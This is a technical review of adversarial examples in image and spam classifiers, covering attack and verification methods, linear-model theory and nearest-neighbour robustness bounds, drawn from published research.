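# Adversarial vulnerability across model classes, from linear models to vision transformers

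## Adversarial examples, the model classes compared, and three kinds of explanation

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one of a fixed set of labels. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although its correct label is still the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), where they reported such inputs for every neural network they studied. Researchers were already getting spam past linear filters in 2004 by editing the e-mails, according to Serban, Poll and Visser's *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020).

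In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Many people had taken the 2013 result for a flaw specific to deep neural networks. It is hard to find out which other kinds of classifier share the problem, how badly, and why, because a method that finds adversarial examples for one kind of model may not work on another.

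The best-known illustration comes from the same 2014 paper. Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda to make GoogLeNet, a neural network for labelling photographs, mislabel it. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The two pictures look the same to a human, but the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%. The radiology overview *Convolutional neural networks* reprints this result.

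### Definition and measures

Croce and Hein give a standard formal version in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). A classifier computes a score $g_k$ for each label $k$ and outputs the label with the highest score. Suppose it correctly assigns input $x$ to label $c$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq c, \qquad d(x,z) \leq \epsilon, \qquad z \in \mathcal{D}.$$

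Here $d$ is a distance, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of valid inputs (for images, pixel values between 0 and 1), and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The formula assumes, but does not guarantee, that the correct label stays the same when $\epsilon$ is small, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). This assumption can fail. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey.

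The distance is usually a norm, a way to measure the size of a change. L0 counts the altered features, L1 adds up the sizes of the alterations, L2 is their Euclidean length, and L-infinity is the size of the largest one. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each image is 28 by 28 pixels. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 784 in L0, 78.4 in L1, 2.8 in L2 and 0.1 in L-infinity. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in all four. The first change is one-tenth the size of the second in L-infinity but larger in the other three norms, so a claim about robustness means little without a specified norm.

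Researchers mainly report vulnerability as either smallest perturbation or robust accuracy. The smallest perturbation is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within a perturbation budget $\epsilon$. With a perfect attack, a correctly classified input would count as robust exactly when its smallest perturbation exceeded $\epsilon$.

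### How the models reach a prediction

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products. With two labels, it picks one if the sum exceeds a threshold and the other if it doesn't, so the boundary between the labels is flat.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples instead of fitting a formula to them. To classify a new input, it finds the $k$ closest stored examples and outputs their most common label.

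A decision tree routes an input through a chain of threshold tests, such as whether pixel 212 exceeds 0.4, until it reaches a leaf that holds a label or a score. A tree ensemble, such as a random forest or a set of boosted trees, combines many trees by voting or adding their scores. Its output is constant inside box-shaped regions and changes abruptly at their boundaries.

Kernel machines, the most familiar being the support vector machine, also compare a new input with training examples. They measure each similarity with a function called a kernel, then add up the similarities using learned weights. With the common Gaussian kernel, similarity falls smoothly towards zero as the distance between the input and the training example grows.

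A generative classifier models what inputs with each label look like. For a new input, it estimates how probable that input is under each label, multiplies that probability by how common the label is, and picks the label with the largest product.

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so each unit in the first layer depends only on a small patch. Units in later layers depend on larger areas, and a final linear layer turns the result into scores. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers. Its attention layers mix information between all the patches, using weights computed from the image, and a final layer produces the scores.

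For an attacker, the main practical difference is whether the model's score has a useful gradient, which measures how the score responds to a tiny change in each feature. Neural networks and logistic regression (a linear model that outputs probabilities) have one, but trees and nearest-neighbour votes do not. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) also lists support vector machines as non-differentiable. This seems too strict, because the score of a kernel machine has a gradient wherever its kernel does.

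### Attacks that follow the gradient

A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, or not even those. The usual white-box method is projected gradient descent, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes as the standard benchmark attack. For an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

1. Choose a loss $L$, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse.
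2. Start at a random point within distance $\epsilon$ of the original input $x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input feature.
4. Move each feature by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Clip any feature that has left the permitted range back to its edge.
6. Repeat from step 3, and restart from other random points if time allows.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\Pi$ for the clipping,

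$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right).$$

The panda needed only one such step, of full size $\epsilon$. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method.

The same loop also serves as a defence. Adversarial training means training on inputs perturbed to be as damaging as possible within a budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts,

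$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

in which the attacker chooses the perturbation $\delta$ to maximise the loss and the trainer chooses the parameters $\theta$ to minimise what remains. They trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. One gradient step cut that to 56.1%, seven steps of projected gradient descent to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. The network was the same throughout, and only the effort of the attack changed.

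Croce and Hein blamed many inflated robustness figures on badly chosen step sizes and loss functions. Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks that need no tuning and counts an input as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that halve their step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, uses the gradients of the scores to look for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the scores. It makes random changes and keeps those that move the scores closer to a misclassification.

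AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 published models with no random component. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

### Models without gradients, and gradient masking

Three of AutoAttack's four parts cannot run on a tree ensemble, but query-based attacks can, because they only need to submit inputs and read the outputs. Some, like Square Attack, use the model's scores, while others use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack, which is label-only, moves along the decision boundary to find points closer to the original input. Carlini and colleagues report that it often rivals the best white-box attacks at finding small perturbations, though it needs many more queries. An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a different model, the source, and submit them to the target. Examples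 that also fool the target are said to transfer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the usual measure, the fooling rate, as the share of examples fooling the source that also fool the target.

A gradient attack can fail even on a classifier with one feature $x$ that outputs label A when $x$ is below 0.5 and label B otherwise, with a score of 0 or 1. The input 0.48 lies 0.02 from the boundary, so a perturbation budget of 0.03 is enough to change its label. But the score is flat everywhere except at the boundary, so its gradient at 0.48 is zero and projected gradient descent started there never moves. An evaluator who relied on the attack would call the input robust, even though querying the model at 0.51 returns label B. A random start might land past the boundary in one dimension, but it is little help when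 hundreds of features have to change together.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. Tree ensembles mask their gradients unintentionally because they are sums of step functions. Neural networks can also mask theirs, as in a CIFAR-10 network Croce and Hein describe, whose scores were so large that the computed gradient rounded to zero almost everywhere. Their ensemble of four attacks reduced the network's robust accuracy to 40.2%, compared with 79.7% under one of its gradient attacks alone. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's predictions, made ordinary projected gradient descent estimate its robustness much more accurately.

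In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of the nine defences one leading conference had accepted that year relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. When a defence contained step functions or other non-differentiable parts, they ran the model unchanged but substituted a smooth approximation for those parts when computing the gradient. This is an adaptive attack, one designed around the particular model or defence being tested.

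Their paper also lists five warning signs of masking: single-step attacks beat many-step ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget does not help the attacker, and an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that these signs do not cover every case, so a defense that shows none of them may still rely on masking.

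### Why attacks give only an upper bound

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, since a better attack might succeed. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and the smallest perturbation found is an upper bound on the true minimum. The gap can be large even for closely studied models. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019), a new attack lowered the bound on robust accuracy for an adversarially trained MNIST network by over 22 percentage points compared with an extensive run of projected gradient descent.

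Verification can find the vulnerable images that an attack misses. In many networks, each unit either outputs zero or passes its input through unchanged. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), encoded each unit's state as a variable that is 0 or 1, wrote everything else as linear constraints, and gave the problem to a solver. Given enough time, the solver either finds an adversarial example within the budget or proves that none exists. For one MNIST network at an L-infinity budget of 0.1, projected gradient descent found errors on 4.11% of test images, while the exact figure was 4.38%, so the attack missed about 6% of the vulnerable images. For a network of the same design trained and tested at a budget of 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%, so it missed about 20%.

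Exact verification is slow because the underlying problem is NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) notes that an earlier verifier could take a few hours to check one input to a network with 300 hidden units. Tjeng and colleagues handled a much larger network, with 4,804 units, by proving that most units could not switch state within the perturbation budget. Only about 121 could on average, and verifying an image took 3.5 seconds. Incomplete verifiers are faster, but they give only a guaranteed lower bound and leave some inputs undecided. All these methods need a prediction rule that can be written as constraints, but they don't need a gradient, so tree ensembles can be analyzed exactly too.

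### Three kinds of explanation

A data-level explanation attributes vulnerability to properties of the data that any accurate classifier encounters. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed the leading version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argue that ordinary data contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. If so, every model class that reaches high accuracy using these patterns should be vulnerable, and attacks should transfer widely because different models have learned the same patterns. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) interprets the observed transfer this way.

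The account has critics. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful in the way natural features are. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates out "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of model weights and do not directly use non-robust features. Such bugs would presumably transfer poorly to other models.

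An architecture-specific explanation attributes adversarial vulnerability to the form of the model, so a different form would remove it. Goodfellow and colleagues gave an explanation of this kind when they proposed that networks fail because they behave too linearly. If they are right, linear models and near-linear networks should be vulnerable, while sharply nonlinear models should resist attack. Attacks should also transfer between models that share the harmful form and mostly fail on others.

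A training-level explanation is that robust solutions exist within the model class, but the usual training does not find them. Goodfellow and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a large enough network can represent a function that stays constant around each training point, but that ordinary training does not require it to learn one. If this explanation is right, robustness should vary widely within a single class depending on how the model was trained, and adversarial examples should transfer poorly from ordinary models to robustly trained ones. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with these predictions. Their adversarially trained network was about 86% accurate on adversarial examples built on an ordinarily trained copy, barely below its clean accuracy, but only 64.2% accurate on examples built on a second adversarially trained copy. Architecture also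 mattered, since their smallest networks, when trained against the strong attack, learned only to output the same label every time.

These explanations can all be true, and their predictions overlap. Wide transfer, for instance, is weaker evidence for the data-level view than it looks, because nearly all classifiers learn by reducing average error on unaltered data, and this common objective could also lead them to make the same mistakes.

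### Conditions of a fair comparison

Separating the explanations requires comparing model classes on the same data, in the same norm and at the same budget. The choice of data alone can outweigh everything else. The MNIST network with 4.38% exact error had a CIFAR-10 counterpart with the same kind of architecture and training. The counterpart's error was roughly 50% at about a thirteenth of the budget, though much of that was ordinary error on unaltered images.

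Clean accuracy should be similar too, because a bad classifier can look robust. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer has no adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average distortion per pixel needed to make linear MNIST classifiers fail on every training image. It was 0.062 for a classifier with 7.4% test error and 0.14 for one with 20% test error, which they had deliberately over-regularized. By distance alone, the worse classifier is more than twice as robust.

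Finally, each class needs an attack that suits it. Carlini and colleagues stress that no attack is strongest on every model, and this condition is the hardest to meet when the models differ as much as a decision tree and a transformer. Equal budgets can also be hard to achieve. When Papernot and colleagues compared transfer between model classes, most of their attacks made changes with an average L1 size of 11.5%, but they could not adjust their decision-tree attack to match, and its changes averaged 1.05%. A low transfer rate from the tree might therefore be due to the tree itself or only to the smaller changes.

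## Exact calculations for linear models

### Evading spam filters

The filters that researchers evaded in 2004 used naive Bayes, a method that scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The filter is a linear model, so an attacker who knows the scores can work out which edits lower the total most.

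Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues ran this attack in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. Their filter missed 94 spam messages before any tampering. When the attacker could add up to 20 words to each message, starting with the words most typical of legitimate mail, the filter missed all 481. Swapping words for synonyms got 408 through. A second filter, designed to anticipate the added words, missed only 93, but they built it with exact knowledge of the attacker's strategy and costs.

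An attacker can also evade a linear filter without knowing its scores. In *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), the attacker only sends test messages and sees which ones the filter blocks. Lowd and Meek trained two linear filters, naive Bayes and logistic regression, on the same 500,000 Hotmail messages, and let the attacker add or remove any of 23,000 dictionary words. The median attack took over 100,000 test messages against either filter. It needed 23 word changes against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression, not counting the runs (16% and 28%, respectively) in which the search never got started. Lowd and Meek attributed this difference to logistic regression having more large weights.

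Lowd and Meek also proved that when features are continuous and each change carries a penalty proportional to its size, the attack with the lowest total penalty alters a single feature, the one with the most weight relative to its penalty per unit of change. This is a special case of a general formula.

### The smallest perturbation

A linear classifier labels an input $x$ by the sign of its score, $w \cdot x + b$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$, whatever the input. This change is a sum of terms $w_i\delta_i$, and under an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ each term has magnitude at most $\epsilon|w_i|$. The worst attack brings every term to its limit, using $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to raise the score or $\delta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$ to lower it. Either one moves the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, and the label can change once this amount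 reaches $|w \cdot x + b|$.

The same reasoning works for other norms. Hölder's inequality states that $|w \cdot \delta| \leq \|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$ when $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and for every $w$ some $\delta$ makes the two sides equal. The smallest perturbation in the norm $p$ is therefore

$$\frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|_q}.$$

Mathematicians call $q$ the dual of $p$.

| Norm of the perturbation | Norm of $w$ to divide by | Best attack |
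|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | L1 (sum of absolute weights) | Move every feature by the same amount |
| L2 | L2 | Move each feature in proportion to its weight |
| L1 | L-infinity (largest absolute weight) | Move only the feature with the largest weight |

The formula gives the smallest perturbation directly, without a search that could miss it. But it ignores the limits on valid inputs, so if pixels must stay between 0 and 1, the true smallest perturbation may be larger.

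Suppose an image has 784 pixels and every weight in $w$ is plus or minus 1/28. The L2 norm of $w$ is then 1 and its L1 norm is 784/28 = 28. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.1 and matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the score moves by 0.1 × 28 = 2.8. If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel and the score change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{784}$ × 0.1/28 = 0.1. Random noise of the same size therefore typically moves the score about 1/28 as far.

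An image with a score of 1 is at an L2 distance of 1 from this classifier's boundary. Its L-infinity distance is 1/28, or about 9 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. Its L1 distance is 28, and a pixel can change by at most 1, so the attacker would have to change at least 28 pixels.

### The linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial vulnerability by the accumulation of small changes across many features. If a linear model has $n$ features and its weights have average size $m$, changing each feature by at most $\epsilon$ can move the score by as much as $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features. They argued that neural networks have the same problem because designers build them from nearly linear components, which are easier to train. They used the same idea to explain why attacks transfer between linear models and neural networks.

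Their simplest test was logistic regression on MNIST threes and sevens. The model misclassified 1.6% of unaltered test images and 99% after the worst-case attack with $\epsilon$ = 0.25. They considered this perturbation size fair because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the altered digits. At the same $\epsilon$, a linear classifier for all ten digits had an error rate of 99.9%, compared with 89.4% for a neural network, although the one-step attack only approximated the worst case for the network.

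These results prove that a model needs no depth or curvature to be vulnerable, but they don't show whether networks fail for the same reason. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested a literal version of the hypothesis that networks are vulnerable because they behave linearly, using networks that are exactly linear within each of many small regions. If that version were true, an image and its adversarial copy should share a region. They did not, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. This rules out the literal version, but a function made of many linear pieces can still be close to linear overall.

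### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, 2016) objected to the argument even for linear models. The attacker's effect on the score grows with the number of features, but so does the score if the weights and pixels keep the same distribution. They enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, a 51-fold increase in dimension, and trained a linear support vector machine on each version. Both models had 2.7% error. Misclassifying 99% of the test digits took an L2 change of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

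They also built a classification problem with 10,000-pixel images and no adversarial examples. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained weights were near zero on the left and equal on the right. By the formula above, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is 0.5, which turns the right half grey, so a person couldn't tell the class either.

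Their alternative explanation depends on the angle of the boundary. Take the classifier that assigns each input to the nearer of the two class averages. Its weights point from one average to the other. If another boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages with its weights at an angle $\theta$ to that line, its L2 distance from each average is

$$\frac{D}{2}\cos\theta,$$

where $D$ is the distance between the averages. As $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees, the boundary comes arbitrarily close to both.

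Such a tilt would normally ruin the classifier's accuracy, but not if it follows a direction in which the data barely vary. Tanay and Griffin give an example in which the variance along one direction is a millionth of the variance along the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees shrinks typical distances to the boundary to about a sixth of their original size, but it changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, so accuracy on an ordinary test set would hardly change.

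Regularization, a penalty on large weights during training, controlled the tilt in their experiments. On the threes and sevens, the angle rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularization to about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level. With weaker regularization than that, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the perturbations became faint noise, as in the panda example. Tanay and Griffin concluded that the strongest adversarial examples of linear models come from overfitting, and guessed that those of deep networks do too.

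Overfitting doesn't explain all their results. When they rescaled every pixel to the same variance before training, test error fell to 1.2%, but the classifier became more tilted, with an angle of about 86 degrees in the original pixel space. The rescaling had put huge weights on pixels at the edge of the image that almost never change. Regularization did not prevent the tilt because it no longer acted on actual pixel values.

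### Weight decay and adversarial training

Halving $w$ and $b$ halves both the score and the dual norm, so the smallest perturbation stays the same. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018) explain in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* that penalizing large weights helps by changing how much each example contributes to the training loss. When the weights are large, correctly classified examples contribute almost nothing, so a few difficult examples determine the boundary. When they are small, nearly every example counts, and the boundary moves towards the one halfway between the class averages.

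They repeated the logistic regression test on threes and sevens with L2 weight decay, which penalizes the L2 norm of the weights, and started training from the difference between the average three and the average seven. Error under the $\epsilon$ = 0.25 attack fell from 99% to 59%, while error on unaltered images rose from 1.6% to 4%. Some of the attacked digits looked ambiguous to a person, so part of the 59% may not strictly be adversarial error.

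Adversarial training of a linear model needs no inner search, because the worst perturbation is already known. With labels $y = \pm 1$ and the logistic loss $\zeta(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, the trainer minimizes the average of

$$\zeta\left(\epsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)\right).$$

Each example has to be on the correct side of the boundary by a margin of $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. (Galloway and colleagues point out that the version printed in 2014 misplaced the label, which turned the penalty into a reward for one of the two classes.)

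Trained this way with $\epsilon$ = 0.25, the same kind of model had about 4% error on unaltered images and 29% under attack. Galloway and colleagues prefer weight decay because the adversarially trained model failed against an L0 attack, in which turning on the few pixels with the most extreme weights reduced its accuracy to chance. This happens because training against L-infinity attacks keeps the dual norm, the L1 norm of $w$, small. That tends to concentrate the weight on a few pixels, which an L0 or L1 attacker can exploit. Their model with an L1 weight penalty had the same weakness, while L2 weight decay held up reasonably well against both attacks. But at equal clean error, adversarial training did better in their figures against the attack used in training, so the better method depends on the attack's norm.

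Weight decay also affects robustness in deep networks. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) compared adversarially trained networks that differed in weight decay but had similar clean accuracy, and the strongest weight decay gave the best robustness.

Recent theory uses linear models to separate true adversarial examples from perturbations that change the correct label. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the correct label depends on a true weight vector $w_\star$, and allow only perturbations that leave the true score unchanged. The attacker can then exploit only $\hat{w}_\perp$, the part of $w$ perpendicular to $w_\star$. With no constant term $b$, the L2 norm of the smallest successful perturbation becomes $|w \cdot x| / \|\hat{w}_\perp\|_2$. A classifier whose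 weights point in the same direction as $w_\star$ has no adversarial examples of this kind.

In high dimensions, a linear model can be vulnerable even when its weights are nearly correct. Suppose the features are independent and Gaussian, the learned weights have a correlation of 0.9 with the true ones, and the L2 budget is 5% of an input's typical length. Their formula then gives a 46% chance that an attack exists with 784 features, and almost 100% with 40,000. The experiment with enlarged digits gave a different result because the extra pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, whereas here every feature varies independently and brings its own error in the weights.

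Vilucchio and colleagues recommend penalizing the norm of $w$ that is dual to the attack norm, much as the adversarial loss above does. Other work analyzes the training process. For example, *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) studies the exact dynamics of adversarial training under stochastic gradient descent.

### One robust feature and many weak ones

A linear classifier can also be fragile with unlimited training data and little tilt. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a classification problem with labels $y = \pm 1$. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ remaining features is Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

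With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the label barely better than a coin toss. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03, three times as large. So a linear classifier that outputs the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the first feature alone.

An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift every weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label. For $y = +1$, this moves the centre of the features' average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. Each change is only 6% of the feature's standard deviation. The weights are all $1/d$, so their L1 norm is 1, and a typical score is 0.03. By the dual-norm formula, a typical input therefore lies 0.03 from the boundary, which is half the attacker's budget. Reversing the first feature's sign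 would take a change of more than 1.

Averaging makes the classifier both accurate and vulnerable to small perturbations. It lets the classifier use signals far weaker than the noise in any one feature, but an attacker needs to overcome only the signal. With more weak features, the classifier can reach the same accuracy with a smaller $\eta$, so a smaller perturbation can change its prediction.

Tilting does not explain the averaging classifier's vulnerability in this problem. With these numbers, its weight vector is only about 17 degrees from the line between the class averages, and the nearest-average classifier fails under the same attack. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that their reference classifier can also have adversarial examples, and here it has them for nearly every input.

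No other model class would escape, either. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this problem (here $\delta$ is an error rate) has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against a budget of $2\eta$ or more. With $p$ = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate can be at most 19% accurate under attack. The proof rests on the fact that the shifted weak features have exactly the distribution of the opposite class. Whatever a classifier gains from them on ordinary data, it loses under attack.

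Training still determines which linear classifier results. When the weak features are slightly stronger, they prove that an ordinary support vector machine is more than 99% accurate on clean data and less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training gives the weak features zero weight, which makes the classifier 95% accurate in both conditions for any perturbation budget below 1. This fits the training-level explanation, but the data determine the 5% error that comes with robustness. In *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, Wang (2021) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that clean and robust accuracy are more likely than not to be misaligned for linear and kernel classifiers.

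The construction assumes that no classifier can be both robust and almost perfectly accurate, which may not hold for photographs. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a linear classifier trained to tell MNIST fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training did not. Ordinary training also produced a robust classifier when they kept only the well-correlated pixels. As they added back more of the weakly correlated ones, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

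## Theorems and measurements for nearest-neighbour classifiers

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. Elementary geometry gives a radius within which no attack can succeed, although the dual-norm formula for linear models doesn't apply because the classifier has no weights.

### A guaranteed radius

Suppose the nearest training example of the predicted class lies at distance $a$ from an input, and the nearest example of any other class lies at distance $b$. By the triangle inequality, a perturbation of length $t$ changes the distance from the input to any fixed point by at most $t$. After the perturbation, the predicted class still has an example within $a+t$, and every example of another class is at least $b-t$ away. The prediction therefore cannot change while $a+t < b-t$, that is, while

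$$t < \frac{b-a}{2}.$$

If the nearest example of the predicted class is at distance 5 and the nearest example of any other class is at distance 7, the radius is 1. A perturbation of size 0.9, for instance, leaves an example of the predicted class within 5.9 and every example of another class at least 6.1 away. The bound is exact if the input lies on the line segment between the two examples, which are then 12 apart with their midpoint 1 away from the input. In other positions the true distance is larger. If both examples lie in the same direction from the input, they are 2 apart and their midpoint is 6 away.

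*On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves this bound for L2 distance, which nearest-neighbour classifiers normally use, and extends it to other norms. The guaranteed radius is smaller in L-infinity by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, because changing each of $d$ features by $\epsilon$ moves the input by $\sqrt{d}\,\epsilon$ in L2. On a 784-pixel digit, an L2 radius of 1 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 1/28.

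A training example is its own nearest neighbour, so its guaranteed radius is half the distance to the closest example of another class. For a new input, the radius also depends on its distance from the training data.

### Exact smallest perturbations

Each training example has a cell around it, called a Voronoi cell, that contains all the inputs closer to it than to any other example. The smallest perturbation is the distance from the input to the nearest cell with a different label. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, compute it by solving one problem for each training example $x_j$ of another class:

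$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|x+\delta-x_j\|_2^2 \leq \|x+\delta-x_i\|_2^2 \ \text{ for every } x_i \text{ of the predicted class.}$$

The quadratic terms in $\delta$ cancel in each constraint, so the constraints are linear and a solver can find the exact minimum in polynomial time. For neural networks and tree ensembles, the same task is NP-hard. An MNIST image requires about 54,000 of these minimizations, but lower bounds that are quick to compute rule out all but two or three on average.

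An earlier attack moved the input straight towards examples of other classes. With one neighbour, this can miss the smallest perturbation, because the nearest point of a cell need not lie on the line to its training example. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, had believed that the attack was optimal in this case. On 100 MNIST images, the exact smallest perturbation averaged 1.49 in L2, compared with 1.76 for the best of ten straight-line attempts.

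With more neighbours, the attacker can choose which group of examples forms the majority, and the number of problems to solve grows exponentially, so Wang, Liu and colleagues could only bound the smallest perturbation. For distinguishing zeros from eights, its average was between 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour and between 2.18 and 3.79 with nine. Because these ranges overlap, they don't show whether using more neighbours makes the classifier more robust.

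At an L-infinity budget of 0.1 on MNIST, 1-nearest-neighbour had an exact error of 27.1%, while an ordinary convolutional network had an error of at least 81.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the errors were 78.3% and at least 81.9%. The network was more accurate on unaltered images from both datasets. Its error on unaltered Fashion-MNIST images was 9.4%, compared with 23.5% for 1-nearest-neighbour.

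A network trained for robustness does much better than either. The one Tjeng and colleagues verified had an exact error of 4.38% on MNIST at the same budget, about a sixth of the nearest-neighbour figure.

### Uncertain labels

The guaranteed radius can shrink to zero if examples with different labels lie close together. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) proved in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* that if the number of neighbours $k$ is constant, the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction tends to zero as the training set grows, wherever the input does not fully determine the label.

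Suppose that in some region every input has label A with probability 0.9 and label B otherwise, and that $k = 3$. With enough training data, even a tiny ball around an input holds thousands of separate clusters of three neighbouring examples. Each cluster has a 0.1% chance of containing only B labels, so 5,000 clusters have an over 99% chance of including at least one that does. The attacker only has to move the input to that cluster for the classifier to predict B. Yet this classifier is right about 88% of the time on unaltered inputs, close to the best possible 90%.

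The Bayes classifier achieves that 90%. It knows the true probabilities and outputs the likelier label, so it answers A throughout the region. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri proved that $k$-nearest-neighbour approaches the Bayes classifier's robustness as the training set grows if $k$ is of order

$$\sqrt{d\,n\log n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. With a vote this large, the share of each label among the neighbours is close to its true probability everywhere at once, so an attacker can't find an unlucky cluster.

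For MNIST, with 60,000 training examples and 784 pixels, the expression comes to about 22,700, ignoring the theorem's constant. Each digit has only about 6,000 of these examples, so most of the votes would come from other digits. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri consider such values impractical and leave open whether robustness requires them.

### Well-separated classes

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, obtained a guarantee for a single neighbour by assuming that labels are certain. In their model, the inputs of each class lie on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, and the surfaces of different classes are at least $2\tau$ apart. The classifier has to be right everywhere within $\epsilon$ of these surfaces, where $\epsilon < \tau$. This holds if every point on a surface has a training example of its class within

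$$\delta \leq 2(\tau - \epsilon).$$

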